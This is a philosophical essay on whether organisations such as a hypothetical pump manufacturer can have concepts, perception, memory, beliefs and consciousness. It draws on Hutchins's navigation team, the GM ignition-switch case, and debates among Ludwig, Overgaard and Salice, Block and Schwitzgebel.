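His main example is the metre, whose definition the International Bureau of Weights and Measures has refined several times since 1875, though strictly a conference of member states adopts each definition. Suppose the delegates agree that a new standard must be close enough to the old one, precise enough, and reproducible in laboratories around the world. If a different third of them rejected it on each count, a majority would still accept it on each, as with Ahmed, Berg and Clarke. A bureau bound by those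 majority decisions would then have to adopt a standard that every delegate thought inadequate. The votes have always been unanimous, but the rules require only an absolute majority. O'Madagain concludes that the meaning of "metre" can differ from what the people who settle it have in mind, as a court's verdict can differ from the judges' opinions.

In the court's case, none of the judges believes the verdict. The 1983 standard defined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If a delegate had voted against it, she would still have known the next day what "metre" meant, and could have used the word as well as anyone. The bureau's decision could differ from every delegate's opinion, but the vote wouldn't give the bureau a concept that the delegates lacked.

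Settling what a word means is also different from understanding it. From 1889 to 1960 the length of a platinum-iridium bar near Paris defined the metre, and the bar had no concepts. O'Madagain could reply, correctly, that the bar defined the metre only because a conference chose it. But then the conference has a better claim to concepts than the bar because of what it can do with the standard, such as comparing it with earlier ones and replacing it with a better one.

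O'Madagain needs to define a concept thinly, as whatever determines what a part of a belief is about. Rupert had argued that groups can't have concepts, because the leading theories tie concepts to things like perceptual states, which groups lack. O'Madagain replies that concepts don't by definition involve perception. Some theories identify a concept by the inferences it licenses, and Christopher Peacocke treats concepts as abstract objects that could exist without entering anyone's mind. Since these theories aren't absurd, we can't rule out group concepts by definition. But the theories may be false, and a company could meet the thin definition without having anything that explains its behaviour.

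The metre is a better example of how one person's concept can depend on a group. O'Madagain imagines two physicists who disagree about whether a metre is longer than 1/300,000,000 of the distance light travels in a second. They can disagree only because both mean by "metre" whatever the bureau has accepted. Fodor held that when I defer to other people about what "elm" means, the chain ends with a botanist who defers to nobody, whereas here it ends with a vote. *Group-Level Cognition* argues that writers on group minds have confused the claim that groups have a psychology with the "social manifestation thesis", which is about the psychology of individuals. O'Madagain's example concerns the physicists' own concepts, so it supports a thesis about individuals more directly than it supports the claim that groups have concepts.

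### Getting an order wrong

A more demanding test is whether the pump manufacturer can misapply a concept, correct the mistake, and use the concept for something new. Suppose the sales department starts entering letters of intent, which customers can withdraw, as orders, and everyone in the department calls them orders. They aren't orders by the standard the company uses in its contracts and invoices, so the company has made a mistake about its orders. If "order" meant whatever the staff typed into the order book, this mistake would be impossible.

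Suppose a company's accounts department compares orders with deliveries every quarter. In June a clerk notices that forty orders never led to a delivery. An auditor finds that they were letters of intent entered as orders, and a manager changes the entry form so that it asks for a signed contract. If the clerk had been ill, someone else would have made the comparison, so the company has a way of finding and correcting its mistakes that doesn't depend on any particular person. But it was the auditor, not the procedure, who recognised that the letters weren't orders, and she could do so only because she knew what an order was. The procedure determined when she used that concept and made sure that the result lasted.

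Using a concept in a new way raises the same difficulty. Suppose a new law requires manufacturers to report how much energy they use per order. Nobody at one company has ever put its order and energy figures together, but its order book and electricity records use the same dates and plant names, and the company files its report. It has combined its concept of an order with its concept of energy use for the first time. Somebody had to read and understand the law, though, and a sceptic will say that this person combined the concepts.

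The company therefore passes all three parts of the test, but each time it relies on someone who already has the concept. A functionalist can accept this and reply that the company's concept consists of the whole practice, including the auditor. This is a good reply, because the practice outlasts any auditor and sometimes overrules one. But the members' own capacity explains more of what happens here than it does for any other capacity in question.

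### Three ways for a company to notice a fall in orders

To perceive something, a person or organisation must be in a state that the thing causes, that changes as the thing changes, and that can guide action. Some philosophers would add that perceiving has to feel like something. Even without that requirement, whether a state counts as perception depends partly on how the person or organisation got the information.

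Suppose a clerk at the pump manufacturer reads in a report that orders fell by nine per cent in September, and types the figure into the forecast. She has read about the fall without seeing it happen. If the company learns about its orders only in this way, it is like someone who learns of events by reading about them. Even to read the report, the company uses the clerk's eyes and her understanding of English, so this is a clear case of borrowing.

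A sensor can guide a company's actions without any member perceiving what it records. Suppose a counter records each pump that leaves the production line, and a database uses the count to order steel overnight, when nobody is at work. The counter alone gives the company very little perception, because a low count could mean that production has dropped or that the counter is broken, and the database would respond to both in the same way. A person who sees an empty conveyor belt can check by looking from the other side. The company gets closer to this if it also weighs lorries at the gate and has a routine for investigating when the two figures disagree. It can then partly distinguish a change in the factory from a fault in its equipment.

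In the most interesting case, an organisation responds to a pattern that none of its members has noticed. For example, forty sales representatives each hear from one or two customers that next year looks quiet. None of them thinks much of it, and each ticks a box marked "deferred". The sales system adds up the ticks, the total passes a threshold, and the purchasing software cuts next month's steel order by a tenth before anyone has looked at the total. The company's response depends on what each representative heard, but none of them heard that orders were falling. The company responds to the fall all the same, much as a person can see a lorry although no cell in her retina does.

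The company itself seems to have this capacity, but only in a limited form. The total can trigger a smaller steel order and perhaps a warning light. If the finance committee wants to use it for anything else, such as deciding which plant to close, somebody has to read it, and the explanation again depends on what that person saw and understood. So if the company perceives that orders are falling, its perception has far fewer uses than a person's. This limited capacity is still enough to answer the claim that information about the world can reach a company only through a member's perception.

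### Fixing a ship's position

Edwin Hutchins, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), studied a real team whose members pass information to one another in this way. He observed sailors navigating a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*. Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes.

1. The plotter, who sits at the chart, chooses three landmarks whose directions from the ship are well spread out.
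2. The recorder, beside him, tells two bearing takers over a telephone line which landmarks to find. They stand outside, on either side of the ship.
3. Each bearing taker finds a landmark, such as a lighthouse, in a telescopic sight mounted over a compass dial.
4. At a set time the recorder tells them to mark. Each reads off the direction of his landmark in degrees and reports it.
5. The recorder writes the bearings in a log and passes them to the plotter.
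6. The plotter sets each bearing on a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
7. Ideally, the three lines cross at a point. In practice they make a small triangle, and a large triangle tells the plotter that one of the bearings is wrong.
8. From the ship's position, heading and speed, the plotter works out where it will be at the next reading, and uses this to choose new landmarks.

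The bearing takers don't have to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't have to see the land. The same information is first an angle in a telescope, then a spoken number, then a written number, and then a pencil line. Hutchins regards the whole process as a computation, and argues that a team can have different cognitive properties from its members.

A sceptic can point out that at every step a person sees, hears or writes something, and that the plotter ends up knowing the ship's position. The team is quicker and more accurate than any sailor would be alone, but we don't need to credit it with a belief about where the ship is if the plotter already has one.

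Another episode is harder to explain in this way. As the ship was coming into harbour it lost power, and its gyrocompass failed. The bearing takers could now measure directions only relative to the ship's own heading, so for each landmark the team had to calculate:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own magnetism, and variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north at the ship's location. At first the plotter and the recorder did these sums in different orders, repeated work and made mistakes. After about thirty lines of position, they had settled into a division of labour that saved much of this effort. Nobody had designed it, but each man had adjusted his part to what the other gave him. According to Hutchins, the team was using the efficient arrangement before any member had worked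 out what it was.

### Huebner's criteria

In *Macrocognition*, the philosopher Bryce Huebner ascribes a mind to a group when specialised subroutines work together to produce goal-directed behaviour that matters to the group. In his view, whether a group has a mind depends on how its parts are coordinated and integrated. His argument in *Genuinely collective emotions* that some groups have emotions likewise relies on how complex their computations are and how well they integrate information.

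The navigation team meets this standard well. If someone cut the telephone line and took away the log, the same sailors with the same skills would produce no position. Each sailor does a specialised job, and the team combines the results in time to steer the ship.

But Huebner also warns against ascribing a mind to a group whose structure simply carries out the aims of a few powerful people, or whose behaviour emerges from simple rules that each individual follows. The Navy designed the standard procedure so that the captain would know where his ship was, so it seems simply to carry out a few people's aims. The arrangement that developed after the gyrocompass failed is a better candidate because no one in authority planned it, although it still served the captain's aim of not running aground.

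Huebner's warning seems to count against the claim that the pump manufacturer intends to close its plant, because three directors passed the resolution and told other people to carry it out. Better evidence would be something the departments do together that the board didn't prescribe. For instance, purchasing, production and sales might have gradually adjusted to one another until they were producing reliable forecasts by a method that nobody could describe.

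Huebner thinks there are many kinds of collective mind, some more like a honeybee's or a cat's than a human's, and that groups are unlikely to be believers in the fullest sense. He also writes on his university page that some groups can be in cognitive states in precisely the same sense as individuals. The two claims are compatible if cats have cognitive states in that sense too. But an intention to close a plant by March requires a concept of March, which a cat doesn't have. So someone could accept everything Huebner says about group minds and still deny that the pump manufacturer has this intention.

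### Memory without a rememberer

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, recommend looking at one capacity at a time rather than arguing about what makes something cognitive in general. They treat group cognition as a special case of the idea that a larger system containing a human being can think. After reviewing studies of group memory and group problem solving, they conclude that we can properly ascribe to groups some of the capacities we ascribe to people.

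Memory is probably the best example. It requires keeping information from the past and retrieving it when needed, so an archive that nobody opens isn't a memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers held that a notebook contains its owner's beliefs only if he has it with him whenever it matters, can easily find things in it, and trusts what it says without checking. A box of letters from 1987 in a warehouse doesn't meet these conditions, but the pump manufacturer's October resolution meets similar ones if managers have the plan in front of them every week and act on it without asking the board whether it meant it.

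Companies also remember how to do things that nobody has written down. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), argued that a firm stores much of its know-how in its routines and keeps that know-how by using them. Suppose the foundry at the northern plant always heats one mould ten minutes longer than the manual states, because castings cracked in 1994. Everyone who was there then has retired, and the newer workers know only that this is how it is done. The company still avoids cracked castings because of what happened in 1994, though no one there remembers it.

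An organisation's memory depends heavily on its members' own memories. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly until their moves settled into interlocking habits. They found evidence that each player stored their own part as a skill, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. The routine therefore depends on both players' memories, since neither player remembers all of it and each part is of little use alone.

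Groups can also divide up what they have to remember. Daniel Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, gave memory tests to couples and to pairs of strangers. Left to themselves, the couples remembered more between them than the strangers did, apparently because each partner could rely on the other to deal with certain subjects. When the experimenters told each partner which subjects to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, because the instructions interfered with the arrangement they already had. Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote (1995) found a similar effect when they trained people to assemble radios. Groups whose members had trained together recalled more of the procedure and made fewer errors than groups whose members had trained separately. The better groups did well partly because their members knew who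 knew what, and a company can lose that knowledge by moving people round, even if nobody leaves.

Two companies could also differ in memory even if their staff had exactly the same thoughts. A second pump manufacturer might be identical to the first except that its database gives a supplier's notice period as sixty days, not ninety, and nobody has looked at the entry for years. The first company will send the supplier its notice in December and the second will send it in January. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, argues for the general point. He concedes that members' attitudes may settle the group's attitudes in some simple groups, but he thinks that such groups are rare and that an analysis purely in terms of individuals' attitudes is usually inadequate. The database entry can be a memory even while nobody reads it, though a sceptic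 may deny this. People also remember many things that they haven't thought about for years, and in both cases what matters is that the information will be there and will guide what happens.

### Information that nobody has put together

Storing two facts is different from drawing a conclusion from them. At the pump manufacturer, individual lawyers and analysts make most of the inferences that matter. The company supplies the figures and the deadline and uses the answer. Some inferences don't need a person, such as planning software's calculation of how much steel a batch of pumps will take, but these follow a fixed pattern and wouldn't help the company decide whether to close a plant.

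Companies often fail to draw conclusions from what their departments know. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom General Motors hired to investigate a faulty ignition switch, described one such case in 2014. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine. The engineers who dealt with the switch treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, because they didn't realise that the slipping switch also disabled the airbags. Other employees investigated crashes in which the airbags hadn't inflated, but for years they didn't identify the switch as the cause. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 crash report, and General Motors had a copy of that report in its files.

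Did the company believe that the switch could disable the airbags? On a functionalist view it did not, at least until much later, because nothing in the company did what such a belief would do. The trooper's report didn't lead anyone to redesign the switch or recall the cars. The company did believe that the switch could slip, since it had warned its dealers about stalling. It had the materials for a conclusion and hadn't drawn it. (Whether a court should add up what different employees know is a separate question.)

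People also hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing. David Lewis recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used these beliefs on different occasions without putting them together. So a believer doesn't have to be perfectly integrated. But once Lewis had all three beliefs in mind together, he could hardly help noticing the inconsistency. In a company, a contradiction between two reports in the same filing cabinet can go unnoticed indefinitely unless a person reads both.

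Suppose the pump manufacturer's service department knows that the three customers who cut their budgets have pumps that are nearly worn out. Together with the sales report, this suggests that orders will recover within two years and that the closure is a mistake. If the two departments normally share such information but didn't this time, the company has overlooked something. If they never share anything, it is harder to say that one believer overlooked it, and we would have better reason to say that each department has its own beliefs.

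### Acting through other people

When the pump manufacturer announces the closure, its spokeswoman does the talking. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how her words can count as the company's announcement. The members of the group authorise her to deliver a message, and the audience must accept this arrangement and recognise that she is speaking in her official role. Her statement then commits the company. She and the members "announce" the closure in different senses. She produces the words, while the members give them the status of an announcement by authorising her.

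Ludwig distinguishes several ways of being an agent. A person can bring something about by doing something else, or do it primitively, that is, not by doing anything else. She can also contribute to something by being part of it, as each person in a ring round a house helps to surround it. He thinks the members of an organisation contribute to its spokeswoman's announcement partly in this way, because their authorisation of her is part of what makes it an announcement.

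The same mechanism works when an agent has more freedom. Suppose a club tells its president to hire some staff, and she hires John Smith and Mary Jones. The club has hired them, but in Ludwig's view it didn't intentionally hire those two people, because its members only intended to hire staff. Agents can also appoint further agents, so that a board authorises a manager, who authorises a transport office, which signs a contract with a haulage firm. Later recruits join in by accepting the whole structure when they take the job, as one can accept a contract without reading the small print. Even if they don't accept it, Ludwig says, the arrangement needs only individual agency at every stage.

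Acting in someone's name isn't enough to make the act theirs. When a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's property, we say that the guardian, not the child, sells the house, because the child never authorised anyone to sell it. Ludwig's distinction between acting in someone's name and acting with their authorisation also fits how people talk about insolvent companies. If a court appointed an administrator who shut the northern plant over the directors' objections, people would probably say that the administrator had closed it, rather than the company.

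On this account, a person performs every primitive act involved in the closure. Directors raise their hands, a secretary types, and a driver puts his foot on the accelerator. The company closes the plant only through what people do. Ludwig accepts that companies do things, but he denies that we need any agent besides the people to explain how.

Realists can accept nearly all of this. When a woman raises her arm, signals travel along her nerves and her muscles contract, but she doesn't fire the nerves as a separate action. Raising her arm is her action because her intention controls it. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit explain a company's control over its members in a similar way, by comparing it to water boiling in a closed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule hits the glass hard enough to break it, but if that one hadn't, another would have, because the water was boiling. The molecule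 and the boiling both explain the crack, at different levels. Likewise, the company's plan makes it very likely that someone will drive the machine tools south, since the transport office will send somebody else if the driver falls ill. The driver's own intentions explain why he was the one who went, and why he went on a Tuesday.

The comparison holds for control, but drivers, unlike molecules, have reasons for what they do. A driver can join a strike, and if all the drivers refuse to go, the tools stay where they are. A cramp can also stop a muscle from moving, but a cramp isn't a refusal. So the company's control over its members is less secure than a person's control over her arm, but it still has some control, because the drivers do go on most days.

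The disagreement is over whether an agent needs primitive acts of its own. One reason to think it does is that if someone does one thing by doing another, and that by doing a third, the series must start somewhere. A realist could say that when a company resolves to close a plant, the series starts with the board's resolution, because the company has no hands of its own to raise. Ludwig will reply that the company is just a group of people, and that the group resolved through its members' votes. So his analysis of proxies rules out a separate agent only if we already agree that a company is nothing more than its members, which the realist disputes.

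Ludwig and a functionalist also disagree about whether a company carries out the details of its plans intentionally. If the transport office chooses a haulage firm to carry out the company's plan, a functionalist can say that the company has filled one of the gaps that Bratman finds in plans, and that it hired the firm intentionally. Ludwig has to say that only the employee who chose the firm hired it intentionally, because the other members did not have that firm in mind. This seems too strict for a large company, because hardly any of its individual transactions would then be intentional on its part, although its competitors, suppliers and customers constantly explain them by what the company is trying to do.

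### Property, contracts and corporate minds

Alan Morrison and Rita Mota, who study business, give a very different list of what an organisation needs. They argue in *A Theory of Organizational Purpose* that the purpose of any organisation is to sustain a corporate mind, a lasting set of beliefs and intentions that drives what the organisation does. In their example, someone wants to build an airport that will take forty years. Investors and cement suppliers won't commit, because the builder may die or lose interest and couldn't manage such a project alone. An organisation can sustain the intention until the airport is finished.

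Morrison and Mota think an organisation needs five attributes to do this well. It must be able to authorise people to act for it, own property, make contracts, deliberate, and take part in conversation, which they call conversability. Authorisation corresponds roughly to the power to act. They give the example of a doctor whose personal views on birth control differ from her hospital's. She should act at work as if the hospital's views were her own, so that other people can rely on the hospital. Deliberation corresponds to inference, since it is meant to keep an organisation's beliefs and intentions consistent so that staff have clear guidance.

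Conversability allows an organisation to state its beliefs and intentions to others, which is close to representing itself. The pump manufacturer has a name, accounts and official statements that begin with "we", but it depends on its staff to recognise when a report that doesn't name the company is about it.

Property and contracts don't appear on the philosophers' lists, and a hermit who owned nothing could still intend to cross a river. Morrison and Mota include them because they make an organisation more credible. A builder's intention to make several tons of concrete is easier to believe if the builder owns the cement. They still allow exceptions, such as professional partnerships, which can use their partners' property.

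The five attributes, however, don't include concepts or perception, and they include memory only through the requirement that a corporate mind should last. An organisation could have all five, and make contracts and confident announcements about the pump market, without getting any information about pumps. Morrison and Mota are asking what allows other people to rely on an organisation's plans, not what allows it to have them. They also hold that the meaning of any state ultimately comes from human minds, as the meaning of a book comes from the people who interpret the marks on its pages. If the pump manufacturer's forecast is about orders only in this way, the company's concepts are borrowed after all, and its corporate mind is something like a book that its members write and consult together. A functionalist would have to deny this and say that the forecast is about orders because of how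 the company uses it.

| Capacity | What does the work at the pump manufacturer | Whose it is | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Contracts, accounting categories, quarterly checks, staff who know what an order is | Disputed | The practice corrects mistakes and outlasts individuals, but staff do the recognising |
| Perception through a report | A clerk who reads it | Borrowed | The clerk does the reading and understanding |
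| Perception through sensors and pooled figures | Counters, databases, the representatives' ticks | The organisation's, within narrow limits | No member notices the pattern, but the total has few uses |
| Memory | Plans, records, routines, knowledge of who knows what | The organisation's | It guides action even when nobody remembers the original event |
| Inference | Lawyers and analysts, with some software | Mostly borrowed | Conclusions often wait until one person has all the facts |
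| Self-representation | Accounts and official statements, staff who recognise the company in a description | Mostly borrowed | The company needs someone to see that a description fits it |
| Action | The plan, the chain of authorisation, the people who carry it out | Disputed | The plan controls what happens, but every primitive act may be a person's |

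## Whether belief and intention require consciousness

The pump manufacturer could have concepts, perception, memory and the power to act without feeling anything. Some philosophers think it would then have no beliefs or intentions, because these require phenomenal consciousness and the manufacturer would lack it. Something is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be it, as there is for a person tasting coffee or a dog in pain.

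1. Only something with phenomenal consciousness can have attitudes.
2. Organisations don't have phenomenal consciousness.

If both are true, organisations have no attitudes.

Many defenders of group attitudes accept premise 2. Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, quote Tollefsen, who doesn't think a group experiences anything except through its members. They also quote Pettit, who wrote in 2003 that his view of group minds was consistent with denying any collective consciousness. Anyone who accepts premise 2 and still attributes beliefs to groups has to reject premise 1.

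Premise 1 must mean either that a believer has to be the sort of thing that is sometimes conscious, or that a believer must be able to bring each of its beliefs to consciousness. It can't mean that every belief is a conscious experience, because people keep their beliefs while asleep.

One argument that belief and intention require consciousness starts from the way we represent things. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. John Searle argues that only consciousness can explain how a mental state presents a thing under one aspect and not another. A functionalist would explain the difference by the effects of Lois's beliefs. When she falls from a building she hopes to see Superman, and it doesn't occur to her to call Clark. Similarly, the pump manufacturer's lawyers might be suing a foundry while the company's buyers, who know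 the foundry only by its trading name, give it more work. Searle doesn't think patterns of behaviour can ever settle which aspect a state presents, so this won't persuade him, but it gives the functionalist an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness.

### Lammer-Heindel and the company without people

Lammer-Heindel argues that we have no reason to think institutions are conscious, though he doesn't try to prove that they aren't. Since he also thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs and desires, he concludes that we aren't justified in ascribing them to institutions.

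He says we have two reasons for ascribing conscious minds to other people. One is analogy. He knows that his own desires lead him to type sentences, so when he sees other people doing similar things, he concludes that they have similar states. The other is that nothing else would explain what people do. When his students hand him sheets of paper covered in English sentences, the only explanation he has is that they understood the assignment and wanted to complete it.

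Neither reason applies to an institution. At the pump manufacturer we would see only people at work, and their own beliefs and desires would explain what they did, as Rupert also argues. Lammer-Heindel accepts that institutions change how people behave. A religious college's rules, for example, may help cause a lecturer to teach courses that promote a faith she doesn't share. But he sees no need to ascribe even the most rudimentary consciousness to the college, because the beliefs and desires of the lecturer and her colleagues still explain what happens.

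A company without any people would be a better test. In 1985 Patricia Werhane imagined one, Robotron, in which robots and computers make products, replace old equipment, answer regulators' questions and pay dividends. Robotron has no employees whose beliefs could explain what it does. Lammer-Heindel still sees no reason to ascribe mental states to it, since its structure and inputs explain its outputs mechanically.

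This argument proves too much, because a neuroscientist who could trace every signal in a student's brain would also have a mechanical explanation of the student's essay. Lammer-Heindel allows that there may be such an explanation for his students, but he doesn't conclude that they have no minds. So a mechanical explanation can't show that Robotron has no beliefs. He could argue instead that the analogy between Robotron and himself is weak, but that is mainly a reason to doubt that Robotron is conscious, and a functionalist about belief never claimed that it was.

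His case therefore depends on the assumption that belief implies consciousness. He supports it by appealing to Franz Brentano's account of mental states, adding that one thing can be about another only *for* someone. He also says it is common sense that trees aren't agents because they have no beliefs, desires or other conscious states. But trees also have nothing that plays the role of a belief, so a functionalist will agree that they aren't agents without assuming that belief implies consciousness.

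### Taking something to be true

Overgaard and Salice argue for the assumption directly, at least for belief. They say that believing something means endorsing it, or taking it to be true, and that nobody endorses a proposition unless they are disposed to judge consciously that it is true. A person may never exercise this disposition, but if she is awake, considers the question, and isn't confused or deceiving herself, what she believes should seem true to her. An organisation that can't make conscious judgements would therefore have no beliefs.

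Overgaard and Salice reach this view partly by rejecting other accounts of endorsement. Endorsing a proposition can't just be representing things as being that way, because a mathematician who assumes there is a largest prime number in order to prove there isn't doesn't endorse her assumption. She is also ready to draw conclusions from it, so endorsement can't just be a readiness to infer. Nor can it be a readiness to act. William Alston described a military commander who has to move his troops without reliable information about the enemy. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives the orders that make most sense if it has. A commander who believed this might give the same orders, but this one has no settled view about where the enemy is.

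They also find it close to incoherent that someone could believe something that would never seem true to her, however alert she was and however carefully she thought about it. They compare her to a person who doesn't like chilli because she isn't disposed to enjoy the taste, even though a pleasure centre in her brain is active when she eats it.

Their other example comes from grammar. English speakers can tell that "Many times have I told him" is correct and that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is not. Something in their minds presumably carries information about when the verb may come before the subject. But most speakers couldn't state the rule, and wouldn't recognise it as something they already believed if they heard it. Stich calls such states "subdoxastic", because they help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. According to Overgaard and Salice, a grammarian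 believes the rule but an ordinary speaker doesn't, because it seems true only to the grammarian.

A functionalist should object that these examples test the parts of a belief's role one at a time, whereas she doesn't claim that representing, inferring or acting is enough by itself. The commander's assumption differs from a belief in many of its effects. He will probably send scouts to look at the hill, keep some troops back in case he is wrong, and avoid telling headquarters that the enemy is there. A speaker uses the hidden rule of grammar to judge which sentences sound right, but she can't use it to write a textbook or win a bet. So the functionalist can deny that either state is a belief without mentioning consciousness.

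By the same standard, the pump manufacturer would be in the commander's position if its finance committee adopted "orders will fall" only as a planning scenario and kept a second budget ready in case orders rose.

Overgaard and Salice reply that hidden states could in principle be richly connected too. But if the hidden rule were so richly connected that a speaker relied on it in arguments, plans and bets, it would be much less obvious that she didn't believe it.

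Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that group belief and individual belief may have different requirements. Overgaard and Salice answer that if certain features are enough for belief in a company, they should be enough in a person too, unless there is a relevant difference. The hidden rule of grammar may well have the features that are supposedly enough for group belief. We would then have to say either that ordinary speakers believe the rule or that companies face a lower standard for no good reason. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines group belief separately, but the functionalist avoids it by requiring belief to play the same role in groups and individuals.

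A thought experiment by Overgaard and Salice suggests that the directors can't make the conscious judgement for the company. They imagine a man called Jack who is partly made of tiny people. Even if the tiny people could consciously judge that some rule of grammar was true, Jack wouldn't believe it unless he could judge it true himself. Also, when a board votes separately on each premise of an argument, it can reach a conclusion that no director is disposed to judge true.

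### Information that is ready for use

Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for general use in reasoning and in controlling action. Access consciousness depends on how information moves, so a company might have it. List holds that group agents certainly can, while Huebner treats it as an open empirical question. The pump manufacturer's forecast is a plausible candidate for an access-conscious state because buyers, lawyers and managers can all use it. If the judgements required for belief need only be access conscious, Overgaard and Salice's argument doesn't rule out company beliefs.

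Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything could have access consciousness without ever having experiences. The two might be the same thing under different descriptions, as water and H2O are, or experience might be what makes information available. Block thinks a single state can have access consciousness without experience. He describes a patient who regarded himself as blind but could read words in a small part of his visual field. The man had no experience of seeing a word and "just knew" which word was there. But he was a conscious person in other respects, and Block rejects the idea that a creature with no experiences at all could have access consciousness. Overgaard and Salice admit that their doubt rests on intuition, but they think their opponents have to show what is wrong with that intuition.

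Overgaard and Salice also argue that access can't explain what it is to bring a belief to mind. While Jack looks for beer in the fridge, his belief about where penguins live may be ready for use even though he isn't thinking about penguins. He still needn't be thinking about them if he also has a second state that represents the belief and is equally ready for use. They suggest that experience is what is missing.

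Their example shows that having information available is different from using it, but it doesn't show that using it requires experience. When someone asks Jack where penguins live, he considers a few places, rejects some and settles on an answer. A functionalist can say that this process brings the belief to mind. The pump manufacturer does something similar when its finance committee puts the forecast back on the agenda, compares it with the latest figures and reaffirms it. Overgaard and Salice can reply that nothing has seemed true to the company. But if "seeming true" means a feeling, they need a reason to think that belief requires the feeling, and the only one they have left is the intuition about the alert person to whom a proposition never seems true. In people, weighing up a question and having an answer seem true normally go together, so the intuition is weak evidence about something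 that could do the weighing without the feeling.

Overgaard and Salice apply their argument only to belief and leave open whether groups could have desires or intentions. That leaves the functionalist little room, because nothing can intend to close a factory without having beliefs about the factory. If their argument succeeds, the functionalist would do better to adopt Björnsson and Hess's position and claim only that companies have states that do what rational agency requires of beliefs.

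### Beliefs without a mind

Baysan agrees that having a mind requires consciousness and that organisations aren't conscious, but he still thinks they can have beliefs. His argument has four premises.

1. Some groups have attitudes, or could have them.
2. Only something with a mind can be in a mental state.
3. Something has a mind only if there is something it is like to be it.
4. There is nothing it is like to be a group.

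He concludes that attitudes are not mental states. Only something with a mind can have mental states, but a weather agency can believe that it will rain even though it has no mind.

Baysan still thinks that people's beliefs involve their minds, so his claim is less absurd than it may sound. When he believes that it is a sunny day, he may also see a blue sky, feel warmth on his skin and hear himself remark on the weather. He suggests that these experiences can together play the role of the belief. Something mental therefore realises the belief in a person, while something non-mental realises it in an agency. On this view, the belief itself has no feel, but believing seems to feel like something because of the experiences that come with it.

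The proposal works only on the version of functionalism in which having a belief is having *some* state that plays the role, whatever that state is. Some functionalists instead identify a belief with the state that plays the role. If they are right, and experiences play the role in Baysan's case, the belief consists of those experiences and is mental after all.

An opponent who is surer that beliefs are mental than that weather agencies have beliefs can keep the other three premises and conclude instead that groups have no attitudes. Someone else might say that groups have one kind of mental state, attitudes, but lack another, experiences. Baysan regards his disagreement with this person as almost verbal, since they differ mainly over how widely to use the word "mental". But his argument does show that the claim that the pump manufacturer believes something is separate from the claim that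 it has a mind, so anyone who accepts the first and finds the second ridiculous isn't necessarily being inconsistent.

### Pettit's mild group consciousness

Pettit became more willing to speak of group consciousness after 2003. In *Consciousness Incorporated* (2018), he accepts that people who form a corporate agent in some sense bring a new consciousness into being. In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel reports that Pettit wants a form of group consciousness substantial enough to interest philosophers but not too "challenging and mysterious". Schwitzgebel finds it hard to tell exactly what this commits Pettit to.

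Placing the new experience in the members, as a mild view could, doesn't give the company a belief if belief requires that things seem true to the believer. The tiny people's judgements didn't give Jack a belief for the same reason. When a director of the pump manufacturer thinks at a board meeting about what "we" should do, she notices different things from those she would notice at home, and a rival's price cut strikes her as a threat although it costs her nothing. The experience is still hers rather than the company's, though the change in it is real and helps to explain how a company can keep to a consistent point of view.

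Answering the objection requires claiming that the company has experiences of its own, in addition to those of its directors, and that seems to be a strong claim.

### The nation of China and the United States

Two thought experiments concern group experience of this stronger kind. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block asks us to imagine a billion people in China imitating a human brain for an hour. Each person does the job of a neuron, exchanging signals with others by two-way radio, and the whole system controls an artificial body. During that hour, the system has the same functional organisation as a person. If functionalism is true of every mental state, the system will be in pain whenever the person it imitates would be. Block finds this very hard to believe. The people holding the radios may be bored or tired, but it seems doubtful that the nation as a whole also feels pain.

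The argument works only if people with radios could reproduce whatever functional organisation matters, and if we can trust our sense that the nation feels nothing. A functionalist might distrust that sense, since it would seem just as odd that a lump of grey tissue could have a headache if we didn't already know that it can. She could also accept that the nation feels nothing and restrict her functionalism to attitudes, as Baysan does. Even then, the example gives little direct support to the claim that companies have beliefs, because the pump manufacturer, unlike Block's nation, doesn't copy the organisation of a human brain. Someone could accept that the nation has beliefs and still agree with Rupert that real companies are too different from people to have any.

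We may doubt that the nation is conscious because its parts already are. Roelofs thinks this is why people resist the idea of group consciousness, but he argues that they are mistaken. A person is conscious and has a conscious part, her brain, so conscious things can have conscious parts. Baysan replies with a variation on Block's story in which every citizen is a zombie, a creature that behaves like a person but has no experiences. The nation seems no more likely to be conscious in this version, so the doubt must have another source.

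Eric Schwitzgebel takes the opposite approach in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Schwitzgebel imagines two alien species that behave intelligently and can talk to us. One has a brain spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light signals. The other resembles a woolly mammoth, but its head contains millions of insects instead of neurons. A materialist who doesn't think that consciousness requires neurons, or a body in one piece, should accept that these aliens are conscious. But the United States also consists of a vast number of parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and as a whole it monitors itself, defends its borders and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel finds no good reason to count the aliens as conscious but not the United States.

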